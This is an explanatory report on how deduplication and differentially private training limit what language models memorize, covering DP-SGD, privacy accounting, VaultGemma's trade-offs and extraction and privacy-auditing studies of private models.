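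Small changes are enough to get past exact matching. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found in *Mosaic Memory* that changing four evenly spaced tokens in a 100-token passage usually leaves no unbroken match of 50 tokens. In that experiment, a membership test scored 0.90 for passages with ten exact copies, 0.87 when the copies had four changes each, and 0.59 for passages that appeared only once.

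Such copies are common in real corpora. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a public corpus whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies in the corpus had, on average, another 3,000 copies that differed by about 10%. If each of those contributes 0.6 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, together they would contribute the same amount as 1,800 exact copies, although the experiments did not test numbers that large.

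Altered copies of a passage, including paraphrases, added to its memorization mainly through the words they shared with the original. Replacing words with others that fit the sentence led to only slightly more memorization than replacing them at random. These results concern memorization of a particular passage. A model can still learn a fact from pages that word it differently, as the paraphrased biographies in *Hubble* showed.

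A developer could respond by removing looser matches, but this would also delete pages that share a template but differ in important facts, such as the results of two football games. Even a thorough search for matching text may not show everything a model can reproduce. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* warns against using overlapping strings of tokens to judge whether a text was in the training data.

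### Effects on knowledge and abilities

Removing repeats generally makes training more efficient. The corpora that Lee and colleagues cleaned shrank by up to 19%, and models trained on them predicted new text at least as well as models trained on the originals, as measured by perplexity, a score derived from the training loss for which lower is better. Removing exact repeats from C4 lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity on Wikipedia text by almost three points, although the model trained on fewer tokens. One possible explanation, which Kandpal and colleagues cite from earlier work, is that memorizing repeated text uses up part of a model's capacity.

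Deduplication also makes test results more reliable. Nearly 5% of the test documents in C4 had a near copy in the training data, as did 14% of those in RealNews. Transformer-XL, an older model, had a perplexity of 10 on test passages with near copies in its training data and 24 on the others. Unless developers remove this overlap, the test partly measures memorization rather than what the model can do.

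Deduplication may make the model see some useful text less often. People may want a model to know a famous quotation word for word, and a model needs memorized facts to answer factual questions without looking anything up. Lee and colleagues also point out that the line naming a text's author is often the part that many pages share. Removing exact duplicates could delete that line and leave the rest, so the model would learn a poem but not who wrote it.

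Lee and colleagues did not measure these losses, and perplexity might not reveal them because it averages over all kinds of text. The loss for widely known facts is probably small, since deduplication keeps pages that state the same fact in different words. It may be larger for exact quotations, which are useful only if the wording is right.

### Effects on safety fine-tuning

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives a deduplicated model and an ordinary one the same safety fine-tuning and then compares their refusals. It is therefore unknown whether deduplication makes this training easier, harder or neither. The two sets of Pythia models could be used to test this with fairly little compute, although the deduplicated models' extra half pass through their corpus would complicate the comparison.

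The closest evidence concerns repeated safety text. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one trained at the end of pretraining on a 219-million-token safety corpus repeated to fill 500 million tokens, and the other trained on a single pass through that corpus. Both then received the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The single pass produced most of the repeated corpus's effect on the main refusal tests. This suggests that the content of the safety text mattered more than the repetition, but it does not show what happens when a developer removes repeats from the rest of the pretraining data.

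### Current practice

Developers now remove far more than the 3% that Lee and colleagues took out of C4. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the data for an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages and removed those with identical extracted text, leaving 97 billion. It then searched for near copies with MinHash and checked most of the candidates by edit distance. This second step cut the web text from 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion, excluding non-English pages, which Reflection processed separately.

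Reflection designed its deduplication process to be fast and to miss few duplicates, accepting that it would wrongly remove some pages. When two pages match, it keeps the one from the preferred source or of higher quality. It also removes any training document that contains at least 30% of the 13-token runs in a test question. Because these steps compare whole documents, many copies of a poem can stay in the corpus if it is quoted on pages that otherwise differ.

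After the cleaning, Reflection deliberately repeated some of the data in training. The final corpus had 13.7 trillion unique tokens, but Beam trained on 23.8 trillion, an average of 1.73 passes. Code got 2.3 passes and scientific and technical text got 2.1. Within the English web text, Reflection repeated the better pages more often.

Two passes are very few compared with the thousands of copies some web text has before cleaning, and each page is a tiny part of such a large corpus. But any page that scores well gets the extra passes, including any personal text on it that earlier filters missed. Deduplication lets a developer choose how often a model trains on a page, but limiting what the model can learn from that page each time requires changing the training algorithm.

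## How differentially private training works and what it costs

Differential privacy (DP) compares two training runs, one on the whole corpus and one on the same corpus minus a single record, such as a page with a phone number. Because the starting weights and the batches are random, each run could produce many different models. Under DP, any given kind of model is nearly as likely to come from one run as from the other. The finished model therefore reveals little about whether the page was in the corpus, and it can't have learned much that only that page contained.

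### The definition

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every two corpora D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set O of possible outcomes, satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

- M(D) is the model that comes out of training on D. It is random, so it has probabilities.
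- O is any set of outcomes someone might care about, such as all the models that would recite the phone number.
- ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4.
- δ (delta) is a small extra probability that covers rare outcomes for which the ratio is larger.

The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits how much a record can either raise or lower a probability.

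Suppose a model trained without the page would output the ten-digit phone number once in ten billion attempts. VaultGemma, Google's privately pretrained model, has ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. With those values, training on the page can raise that chance to at most 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in 1.2 billion.

The same budget protects a yes-or-no secret much less well. If an attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that a patient's file was or was not in the training data, evidence that is 7.4 times as probable in one case as in the other could make the attacker about 88% sure of the answer. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for very large budgets. They say an ε of 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, but cite studies in which even larger values protected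 against attempts to reconstruct training records.

δ has to be very small. A method that ignored its data, except for a probability δ of publishing each record in full, would satisfy the definition even at ε = 0. With ten billion records and a δ of one in ten billion, it would publish one record on average. DP-SGD, the standard training algorithm, does not fail in this abrupt way. Any choice of its settings satisfies the definition for a whole curve of budgets, with a smaller δ at a larger ε, so its protection weakens gradually.

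Researchers also define a one-record difference between two corpora in different ways. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* that a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record implies only a weaker guarantee of 2ε for replacing one record with another. VaultGemma's guarantee is for replacing a record with a blank. The ε values of two models are therefore comparable only if both use the same definition and the same kind of record.

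### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch and moves the weights a little in that direction. DP-SGD changes the calculation as follows.

1. Pick the batch at random, including each record with a small probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients. If a gradient is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
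4. Add the clipped gradients together.
5. Add noise to every coordinate of the sum, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.

The last step uses the expected batch size because the actual size would itself depend slightly on whether a particular record was there.

Here is one step for a toy model with two weights, a limit of C = 1 and a batch of three pages.

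| Page | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Virology | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Poem | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |
| **Sum** | (3.3, 2.4) | | (0.9, 0.2) |

With σ = 0.6, the noise might be (−0.5, 0.3). The noisy sum is then (0.4, 0.5), and dividing it by an expected batch size of three gives an update of about (0.13, 0.17).

Clipping reduces how far the sum shifts when the page with the phone number is removed, from a distance of 5 to 1. Because no page can shift the sum by more than C, the amount of noise can be chosen in advance. The privacy budget does not depend on C, because the noise is proportional to C.

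Clipping distorts the sum of the gradients even before noise is added. It shrinks the largest gradients the most, so the clipped sum points in a different direction from the original. In the toy example, clipping reduces the influence of the page with the phone number to a fifth of what it was and leaves the virology page's influence unchanged.

### Accounting for 100,000 steps

Each step reveals a little about the data, and privacy accounting adds up the total. VaultGemma is the best-documented example for a language model. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues trained it with these settings:

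| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Model size | 1 billion parameters |
| Training data | 13 trillion tokens, mostly English |
| Privacy unit | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Resulting budget | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Thirteen trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences. By that estimate, each sequence had about a one in 24,500 chance of being in any given batch and appeared in about four of the 100,000 steps.

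To see what one step can reveal, take the worst case, in which the page's gradient has the full length C. Let x be the noisy sum measured along the direction of that gradient, in units of C, after subtracting what the other pages contributed. Without the page, x is noise centred on 0. With the page in the corpus, x is noise centred on 1 if the page was in the batch and on 0 if it was not. The ratio of the two probabilities is

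1 − q + q × exp((2x − 1) / 2σ²)

If x = 1, the exponential is about 3.8, so an attacker who knew that the page was either in this batch or not in the corpus would learn something. However, the attacker does not know which sequences were in the batch, and with q at one in 24,500 the whole ratio is only about 1.0001. Random sampling therefore provides much of the protection. In rare cases the noise makes x very large and a single step reveals far more, and δ has to cover those cases.

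The logarithm of this ratio is the privacy loss of the step. Over many steps the ratios multiply, so the losses add. Adding up the worst case for every step would greatly overstate the total, because the worst case does not occur at all 100,000 steps. DP-SGD came with a solution called the moments accountant. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, a 2025 survey, explains that it tracks certain averages of the privacy loss, which add up exactly from step to step, and converts them into an ε and a δ only at the end. The slides for *Deep Learning with differential privacy*, which introduced the method, give an example in which a noise multiplier of 4, a sampling rate of 1% and 10,000 steps result in ε = 1.25 at δ = 10⁻⁵. VaultGemma uses a newer kind of accountant that keeps the whole probability distribution of the loss and so gives tighter results.

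Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, notes that the privacy calculation is exact for an attacker who sees the model after every training step. Developers usually release only the final model, but he conjectures that this makes little or no difference for models as complex as neural networks. Privacy calculations also usually leave out the trial runs that developers use to choose settings such as the learning rate, as Gaponov and colleagues acknowledge for their own experiments.

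The batches must also be random, but random batches vary in size and the hardware needs a fixed size. Sinha and McKenna first loaded data in uniform batches and later switched to random sampling, which gives the best privacy guarantee for the least noise. They pad small batches with blanks and cut large ones. VaultGemma trained on 2,048 chips that each processed four sequences at a time, with 64 rounds per step. This leaves room for 524,288 sequences, 1.2% more than the expected batch. The size of a random batch usually varies by less than 1,500 sequences, so batches almost never have to be cut.

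### Why later steps cannot weaken the guarantee

The guarantee also covers everything people do with the finished model, as long as they don't go back to the training data. This property, called post-processing, follows directly from the definition. Let f be any such operation, let O be a set of its possible results, and let O′ be the set of models that f turns into a result in O. Then

Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ O] = Pr[M(D) ∈ O′]
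≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O′] + δ
= e^ε × Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ O] + δ

So f(M(D)) has the same ε and δ as the model. If f is random, the argument holds for each possible outcome of that randomness, and therefore on average.

The phone number calculation already relied on this, because it treated prompting the model and reading its answer as part of the outcome. The guarantee also covers a thousand prompts, which raise the chance of a lucky guess to about one in ten million. DP still limits the chance that the model reveals the number to about 7.4 times that, plus δ.

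Post-processing also lets developers apply any optimizer to the noisy gradient from step 5 without using more of the privacy budget. Gaponov and colleagues use this to combine DP with Muon, a recent optimizer that reshapes each update before applying it.

Further training is the most important case for controllability. Fine-tuning on other text brought back book passages that an assistant version of Llama 3.1 did not output, because the passages were still in the weights. If the original training was differentially private, no later fine-tuning, pruning or prompting can push the leakage from a single record beyond the guaranteed limit, whereas safety fine-tuning comes with no comparable proof that refusals will last. The guarantee does not cover what the model learns if an attacker or developer later fine-tunes it on a new dataset that contains the same record.

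### Copies and the choice of record

DP protects one record at a time. The protection for k records, called group privacy, follows from removing them one by one. Let D₀ be the corpus with all the copies, D₁ the corpus with one copy removed, D₂ with two removed, and so on. Applying the definition twice gives

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₁) ∈ O] + δ
≤ e^ε × (e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ O] + δ) + δ
= e^(2ε) × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ O] + (1 + e^ε) × δ

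After k removals, the factor is e^(kε) and the last term is (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) × δ. The sum in parentheses has k parts, and the largest is e^((k−1)ε), so the last term is at most k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. A group of k records therefore has a budget of kε, with k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ in place of δ.

The exponent makes the limits rise very quickly. The table applies the formula to VaultGemma's budget and to a phone number that a model would otherwise guess once in ten billion attempts.

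| Copies | Factor e^(kε) | δ for the group | Highest chance of producing the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 55 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 140 million |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 4,100 |
| 12 | 26 billion | more than 1 | no limit |

Seven copies can occur in VaultGemma's training mixture, which drew more heavily on the better sources, but for most sources the number was below three. At 12 copies the δ term alone is greater than 1, so the formula no longer sets a limit, and the same is true for a poem with 500 copies.

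These figures are upper limits from a formula that applies to every DP method, and the true limits for a particular method can be much lower. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) explains that the general formula may combine worst cases that no single method and dataset could produce together. For DP-SGD with 2,000 steps and a sampling rate of 1%, Ganesh found that the exact ε grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, while the ε from the general formula grew exponentially. At the lowest noise level he tested, a standard software library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more. The exact values depend on the noise and the sampling rate, so his result does not directly apply to VaultGemma.

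Developers separately choose what counts as one record. Zhao and colleagues state that DP-SGD protects the unit whose gradient it clips. They trained a model by reinforcement learning on confidential problems, sampling several answers to each. Clipping each answer's gradient separately would let one problem shift the sum by several times C, so they combined all the answers to a problem into one gradient and clipped that. This made the problem the protected record.

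VaultGemma's record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is convenient for training but does not match the units people care about, such as a whole email or diary. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues packed short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. A private email of 300 tokens probably gets the full protection. A diary of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences, and the general formula guarantees very little protection for ten sequences taken together. Because each sequence contains different text, the model may still not learn any one entry, but a fact that comes up throughout the diary is at greater risk.

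The natural unit for protecting a person's privacy is everything that person wrote or that concerns them. Sinha and McKenna agree that user-level privacy would be the better choice where it is clear which data belongs to which user. A company that trains on its customers' messages has a record of this, but someone who downloads a web crawl doesn't.

### Why private models are small and their batches large

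In DP-SGD the noise on the sum does not depend on how many gradients the sum contains. A larger batch therefore dilutes the noise. McKenna and colleagues capture this in the noise-to-batch ratio,

noise-to-batch ratio = σ / B

where B is the batch size. With C = 1, this is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient.

For VaultGemma the ratio is 0.614 / 517,989, or about 1.2 millionths. The noise goes into each of a billion weights, so its total length is the standard deviation times the square root of the number of weights, or about 0.04. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1, and usually much less because gradients from different pages partly cancel. With a batch of 1,024 sequences and the same noise multiplier, the noise would have had a length of about 19 and overwhelmed the gradient.

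The same calculation shows why large models are at a disadvantage. A model with four times as many weights gets noise twice as long, but clipping still limits the gradient to a length of 1. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) derives a related result for single layers. Because the gradient is concentrated in a few directions while the noise spreads over all of them, the useful part of the update shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the layer's width if the learning rate keeps the whole update at a suitable size.

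Limited compute is another reason to train a smaller model. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens processed operations, so a developer who halves the model's size can double the batch size without using more compute.

McKenna and colleagues measured how these effects trade off. They trained BERT models, which fill in masked words in a text, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. They trained each size with 18 noise-to-batch ratios and once without noise, and recorded the loss over up to 128,000 steps. They then fitted a function that predicts the loss from the model size, the number of steps and the noise-to-batch ratio. A privacy accountant can calculate this ratio for any combination of ε, corpus size, batch size and steps, so the function can also predict the loss for combinations they didn't test.

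At a budget of 10²² operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about ten billion for ordinary training. For an ε between 1 and 10, good private configurations usually had between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, while a common rule for ordinary training is 20.

With DP, extra compute also eventually stops helping, which does not happen in the same way without it. The table shows where this happens for ε = 4 and the best loss possible at that point.

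| Records in the corpus | Useful compute (operations) | Best model size | Best batch size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 million | 4,100 | 6.65 |
| 1 million | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19 million | 23,000 | 4.62 |
| 10 million | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 220,000 | 2.81 |
| 100 million | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 880,000 | 1.66 |

Adding records lowers the noise needed for the same ε, because each record then appears in a smaller share of the batches. Enlarging the batch without adding data puts each record in a larger share of the batches, so each doubling reduces the noise-to-batch ratio by less than the one before. Raising ε on its own also has diminishing returns. McKenna and colleagues found steady gains only when compute grew together with either the corpus or ε. Private training therefore reduces model performance most when the dataset is small, such as the records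 of a single hospital.

The exact numbers may not apply to current models, which predict the next token and are much larger. McKenna and colleagues also kept the actual batch size at 1,024 and calculated the effect of larger batches, assuming that only the noise-to-batch ratio matters. A check on their smallest model showed that this assumption is not quite true.

Two results support the overall pattern. VaultGemma's final loss came within 1% of the prediction from a refined version of the same method. Gaponov and colleagues pretrained a 30-million-parameter GPT on 600 million tokens with ε = 8 and found that the best batch size rose from between 32 and 64 sequences without DP to between 1,024 and 4,096 with it. Their best private model reached a loss of 6.33, while an ordinary model trained with a batch of 1,024 reached 4.10. The choice of optimizer changed the loss by at most 0.25 under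 DP, compared with 0.9 without it, so a better optimizer of the kinds they tested would not have closed the gap. Their results come from single runs on a small corpus, where the scaling laws predict that DP hurts performance most.

At VaultGemma's larger scale, the balance shifts to about 53,000 tokens per parameter. Its training processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, over 100,000 steps. By the formula above, this took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The same compute could have trained an ordinary model of about 50 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

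### What the model loses

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2 model, released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
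| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social IQa (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |

The largest relative loss is on TriviaQA, where VaultGemma correctly answers less than a third as many questions as Gemma 3. TriviaQA is the only one of the four tests in which the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing from a list. The large loss also fits the way DP works, since many trivia answers appear in relatively few training sequences. The gap on Social IQa is only three points, but neither model scores far above the roughly 33% expected from guessing.

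Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 probably comes from improvements Google made between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 rather than from DP, because VaultGemma used the data, architecture and training recipe of the Gemma 2 family. An ordinary model with the same data and architecture as VaultGemma would isolate the effect of DP, but the published comparison does not include one. Google's summary that private training is about five years behind is also an average over quite different results. VaultGemma does better than GPT-2 on trivia but clearly worse on HellaSwag.

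Private training also has drawbacks that these scores don't measure. To make such large batches practical, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues shortened the training sequences to 1,024 tokens, so the model never learned to use longer contexts. Sinha and McKenna add that the noise makes training less stable and sudden jumps in the loss more likely.

No larger or more capable language model pretrained entirely with DP appears to have come out since VaultGemma. Sinha's June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, still used VaultGemma as the evidence that DP works at production scale. The scaling laws suggest why progress is slow. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a one-billion-parameter model optimally with DP could require data from a billion people, 10²³ operations and an ε of about 10. Leading open models now have hundreds of billions of parameters.

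### DP in fine-tuning only

Because of these drawbacks, many developers start with an ordinary pretrained model and apply DP only when fine-tuning it on sensitive data. The model has already learned the language and most of the facts it needs, and the noise affects only what it learns during fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics problems with ε = 8. It kept 85% to 90% of the improvement that the same kind of training gave without DP.

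The guarantee from private fine-tuning does not cover what the model learned in pretraining. In the definition, D and D′ are two versions of the fine-tuning data, and both runs start from the same pretrained weights. If those weights already contain the phone number, both runs are equally likely to produce a model that recites it. The inequality holds even with ε close to 0, but the number is no safer. The same is true of a customer's message in the fine-tuning data that was also on a public website during pretraining.

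Private fine-tuning gives no guarantee for the pretraining data, because post-processing extends a guarantee only to later steps, not earlier ones. The noise added during fine-tuning also does not reliably erase what the model had already memorized, and with a low-rank adapter it never reaches the pretrained weights.

Fine-tuning with DP is therefore reasonable for a hospital that only needs to protect its own files. A developer who wants to protect people mentioned in the web crawl has to use DP from the start of pretraining. VaultGemma's developers did this and detected no memorization in their tests. However, Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that those tests probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorized.

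## What can still be extracted from differentially private models

Google's researchers and an outside team each tested VaultGemma for extraction and got very different results. Both used the standard test with 50-token prefixes and suffixes, but they chose passages differently.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues sampled about one million passages evenly across the sources in the training data. They counted both exact continuations and near copies within an edit distance of 10%. They detected some memorization in every non-private Gemma model and none in VaultGemma. With no matches in a million attempts, the true rate for such passages is probably below three in a million. But the non-private rates were already low. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on the models whose recipe VaultGemma follows, describes much less memorization than in the first Gemma generation.

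Diwan and colleagues looked for text that a model was likely to have memorized. They started with 15,000 passages from a public extraction benchmark and had 14,460 left after converting them to VaultGemma's tokens. Each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, its first half has only one continuation there, and its second half does not just repeat a few tokens. The table shows the share of passages that each model completed.

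| Model | Exact | Within 10% edits | Exact, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | – |

When the suffix was 75 tokens long, VaultGemma still completed 4.3% of the passages exactly.

### Why neither result contradicts the guarantee

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one training sequence at a time, and it weakens quickly as more sequences contain the same text. Most of Google's million passages probably occurred in only a few sequences, so the guarantee implies that almost none of them should be extractable. Diwan and colleagues deliberately chose repeated text, for which the guarantee is weaker.

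Five copies would not be enough to explain their result, though. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that an attacker who makes one guess at a secret from a model with (ε, δ)-DP succeeds with a probability of at most

e^ε × κ + δ

where κ (kappa) is the best chance of guessing the secret from everything else the attacker knows. For a passage in five sequences, the group formula turns VaultGemma's budget into ε = 10 and δ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. If the second half of the passage is practically impossible to guess, κ is close to zero and the limit is about one in 600,000. Among 14,460 such passages, we would expect the model to complete none. VaultGemma completed about 1,100.

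Most of those 1,100 passages must therefore be guessable from other text or occur in many more than five of VaultGemma's training sequences. Both explanations are plausible. Five is only the minimum number of copies in the Pile, and VaultGemma's corpus is many times larger. At 12 or more copies, the group formula sets no limit.

Che and colleagues point out that an extraction test can refute a claimed guarantee only if the secret was hard enough to guess beforehand. The tester also has to know how many training records contained the secret. Google has not published VaultGemma's corpus, so nobody outside the company can count those records. In *Two numbers from VaultGemma*, Dreben likewise concludes that neither test disproves the guarantee. He proposes that developers announce before a release which extraction tests they will accept as evidence, so that nobody can choose a favourable one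 afterwards.

If VaultGemma completes 7.6% of passages like those in the second test, Google's million passages can hardly have included more than about 40 such passages, or one in 25,000. With more, the first test would probably have found a match. Such text may really be that rare in Google's filtered corpus, but outsiders can't check this either.

### How much of the 7.6% is memorization

Diwan and colleagues did not run the same test on comparable text that VaultGemma had never seen, so the 7.6% may include passages that the model simply predicted well. They also could not confirm that their passages were in its training data. GPT-2 scored 6% on repeated Pile passages without having trained on the Pile, which gives a rough idea of what prediction alone can achieve. That estimate is probably too high here, because the newer benchmark excludes passages that just repeat a few tokens.

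At least one completion is very hard to explain as prediction. When given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 characters, VaultGemma produced the second half. The chance of guessing those 20 characters is less than one in 10²⁴. The model must have learned the hash from its training data, and its privacy guarantee implies that the hash appeared there many times.

The comparison between models is weaker evidence. Diwan and colleagues conclude that VaultGemma memorizes about 30% less than similar models without DP, but Gemma 2 2B is about twice VaultGemma's size, and larger models generally memorize more. Llama 3.2 1B is closer in size but was trained on different data. VaultGemma is also worse at predicting text in general, which would lower its score even if it had memorized just as much. DP probably reduced memorization of these passages, but the size of the reduction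 is uncertain.

A better test would plant passages before training. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) do this for fine-tuning in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They have a language model write unusual passages, add some of them to the training data and hold back the rest. After training, they give the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and ask for the next ten. They subtract the number of held-back passages it completes from the number of planted passages it completes, which corrects for completions that come from good prediction rather than memorization. For pretraining, only the developer can run this test.

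Diwan and colleagues also looked for personal information without using any training text. They put ten common first names into six templates, such as a sentence ending just before an email address, and made 200 queries. Two outputs contained details of real people that a web search confirmed. One gave a council employee's full name, employer and working email address.

The researchers say this is not calibrated evidence of memorization. They could not check the training data, and a model that has learned common surnames and how organizations form email addresses will sometimes produce a real address without having memorized it. The 1% rate is also hard to interpret because six templates and ten names make only 60 different prompts. With greedy decoding, a repeated prompt always gives the same answer, so at least 140 of the 200 queries added no new output.

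### Secrets planted in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning is cheap enough for outside researchers to plant secrets themselves and train the same model with and without DP. Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text, to which they added about 90 copies of a sentence containing an eight-character code. They gave each model the start of the sentence, collected 1,000 different endings and ranked the true code against them. The resulting score is called exposure:

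exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true code)

With 1,000 candidates, exposure runs from 0 if the true code comes last to about 10 if it comes first.

Du and colleagues compared full fine-tuning and LoRA with prefix-tuning and P-tuning, which leave the model's weights unchanged and train extra vectors that act like a prompt. Without DP, full fine-tuning and LoRA reached the highest possible exposure, while the other two methods memorized much less. DP sharply lowered exposure for full fine-tuning and LoRA even at ε = 50. At that budget, DP guarantees nothing about 90 copies of the code, so the noise gave more protection than the formal guarantee provides.

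Their membership inference attack followed the same pattern. On GPT-2 XL, it ranked a training text above an unseen one 97.8% of the time after full fine-tuning without DP. With DP, the figure fell to about 58% for all four methods, where guessing would give 50%. Reducing ε further made little difference. The loss in performance, however, depended on the method. Full fine-tuning kept the best balance between privacy and performance, while prefix-tuning with DP made the model much worse at predicting text.

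In a larger experiment, reported in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data, each between one and 50 times. They trained LoRA adapters on four models of one to two billion parameters, then gave each model the text just before a planted address or number and checked whether it appeared in the output.

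When fine-tuned without DP, the models began to leak secrets at very different numbers of copies. With ten copies of each secret, Gemma 2 2B revealed 88.1% of the secrets and Llama 3.2 1B revealed 64.4%, while Gemma 3 1B revealed almost none. VaultGemma revealed 6.3% at 20 copies and 45.8% at 50. Private pretraining therefore does not protect data that a developer adds later without DP. VaultGemma leaked less than the others, but it also learned the ordinary tasks in the fine-tuning data less well, so it may just learn more slowly in general.

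With DP at ε = 5, none of the four models leaked any secrets in a total of 9,600 attempts across three training runs per model. Sampling ten outputs per secret also recovered none. Clipping the gradients without adding noise was much less reliable. It delayed leakage in some models, but Llama still leaked every secret that had 50 copies.

The zero result is less impressive for models that learned little. One of the ordinary tasks was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy.

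| Model | Accuracy without DP | Accuracy with DP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 54.1% | 32.4% |

With DP, VaultGemma did no better than guessing, and a model that has learned almost nothing from its fine-tuning data can leak little of it. Gemma 2 2B is the most convincing case, because it did fairly well on the task and still leaked nothing. Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes over the data with and without DP to keep the comparison fair. A developer would normally adjust these settings to make the private model more useful, which could change how much it leaks.

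### The same budget with different settings

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, measured how much the training settings matter by fine-tuning many copies of the same model on the same data with the same ε and δ. They changed only the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, and adjusted the noise for each combination to meet the privacy budget. To exclude barely trained models from the comparison, they kept only those that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in predicting new text.

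One set of experiments used GPT-2 models and 33,000 emails from the energy company Enron, with phone numbers and other contact details as the secrets. The other used Llama 2 models and invented author profiles, with each author's genre as the secret. At ε = 8, some versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others gave it for very few. The spread between versions grew with ε, model size and the amount of data.

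The 80% does not mean that DP failed. The guarantee limits the effect of only one record, but several records gave the same author's genre because the researchers had enlarged this dataset fourfold with paraphrases. A genre is also much easier to guess than a phone number. The surprising result is the difference between models with identical guarantees and almost equal usefulness.

Raising the batch size, the number of training steps or the learning rate increased memorization. In a regression on the Llama results at ε = 16, the learning rate had more than twice the effect of the batch size, with coefficients of 0.068 and 0.029. For the small GPT-2 at ε = 4, it had about four times the effect. The usual advice for getting good performance from DP training is to raise all three, so following this advice may produce a more useful model that has also memorized more.

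The privacy budget does not depend on the learning rate, because DP-SGD applies the learning rate after adding the noise, and post-processing does not weaken the privacy guarantee. But the guarantee is only an upper limit on leakage, so models with the same budget can leak different amounts.

Hu and colleagues tested whether these differences explain their results by using a membership test to estimate how much privacy each model had actually lost. The estimates had almost no correlation with how much the models memorized (−0.13), though the test may have been too weak to detect a relationship. The cause is still unknown, but another possible explanation is that two training runs can have the same ε and δ and still differ at every other point on their privacy curves.

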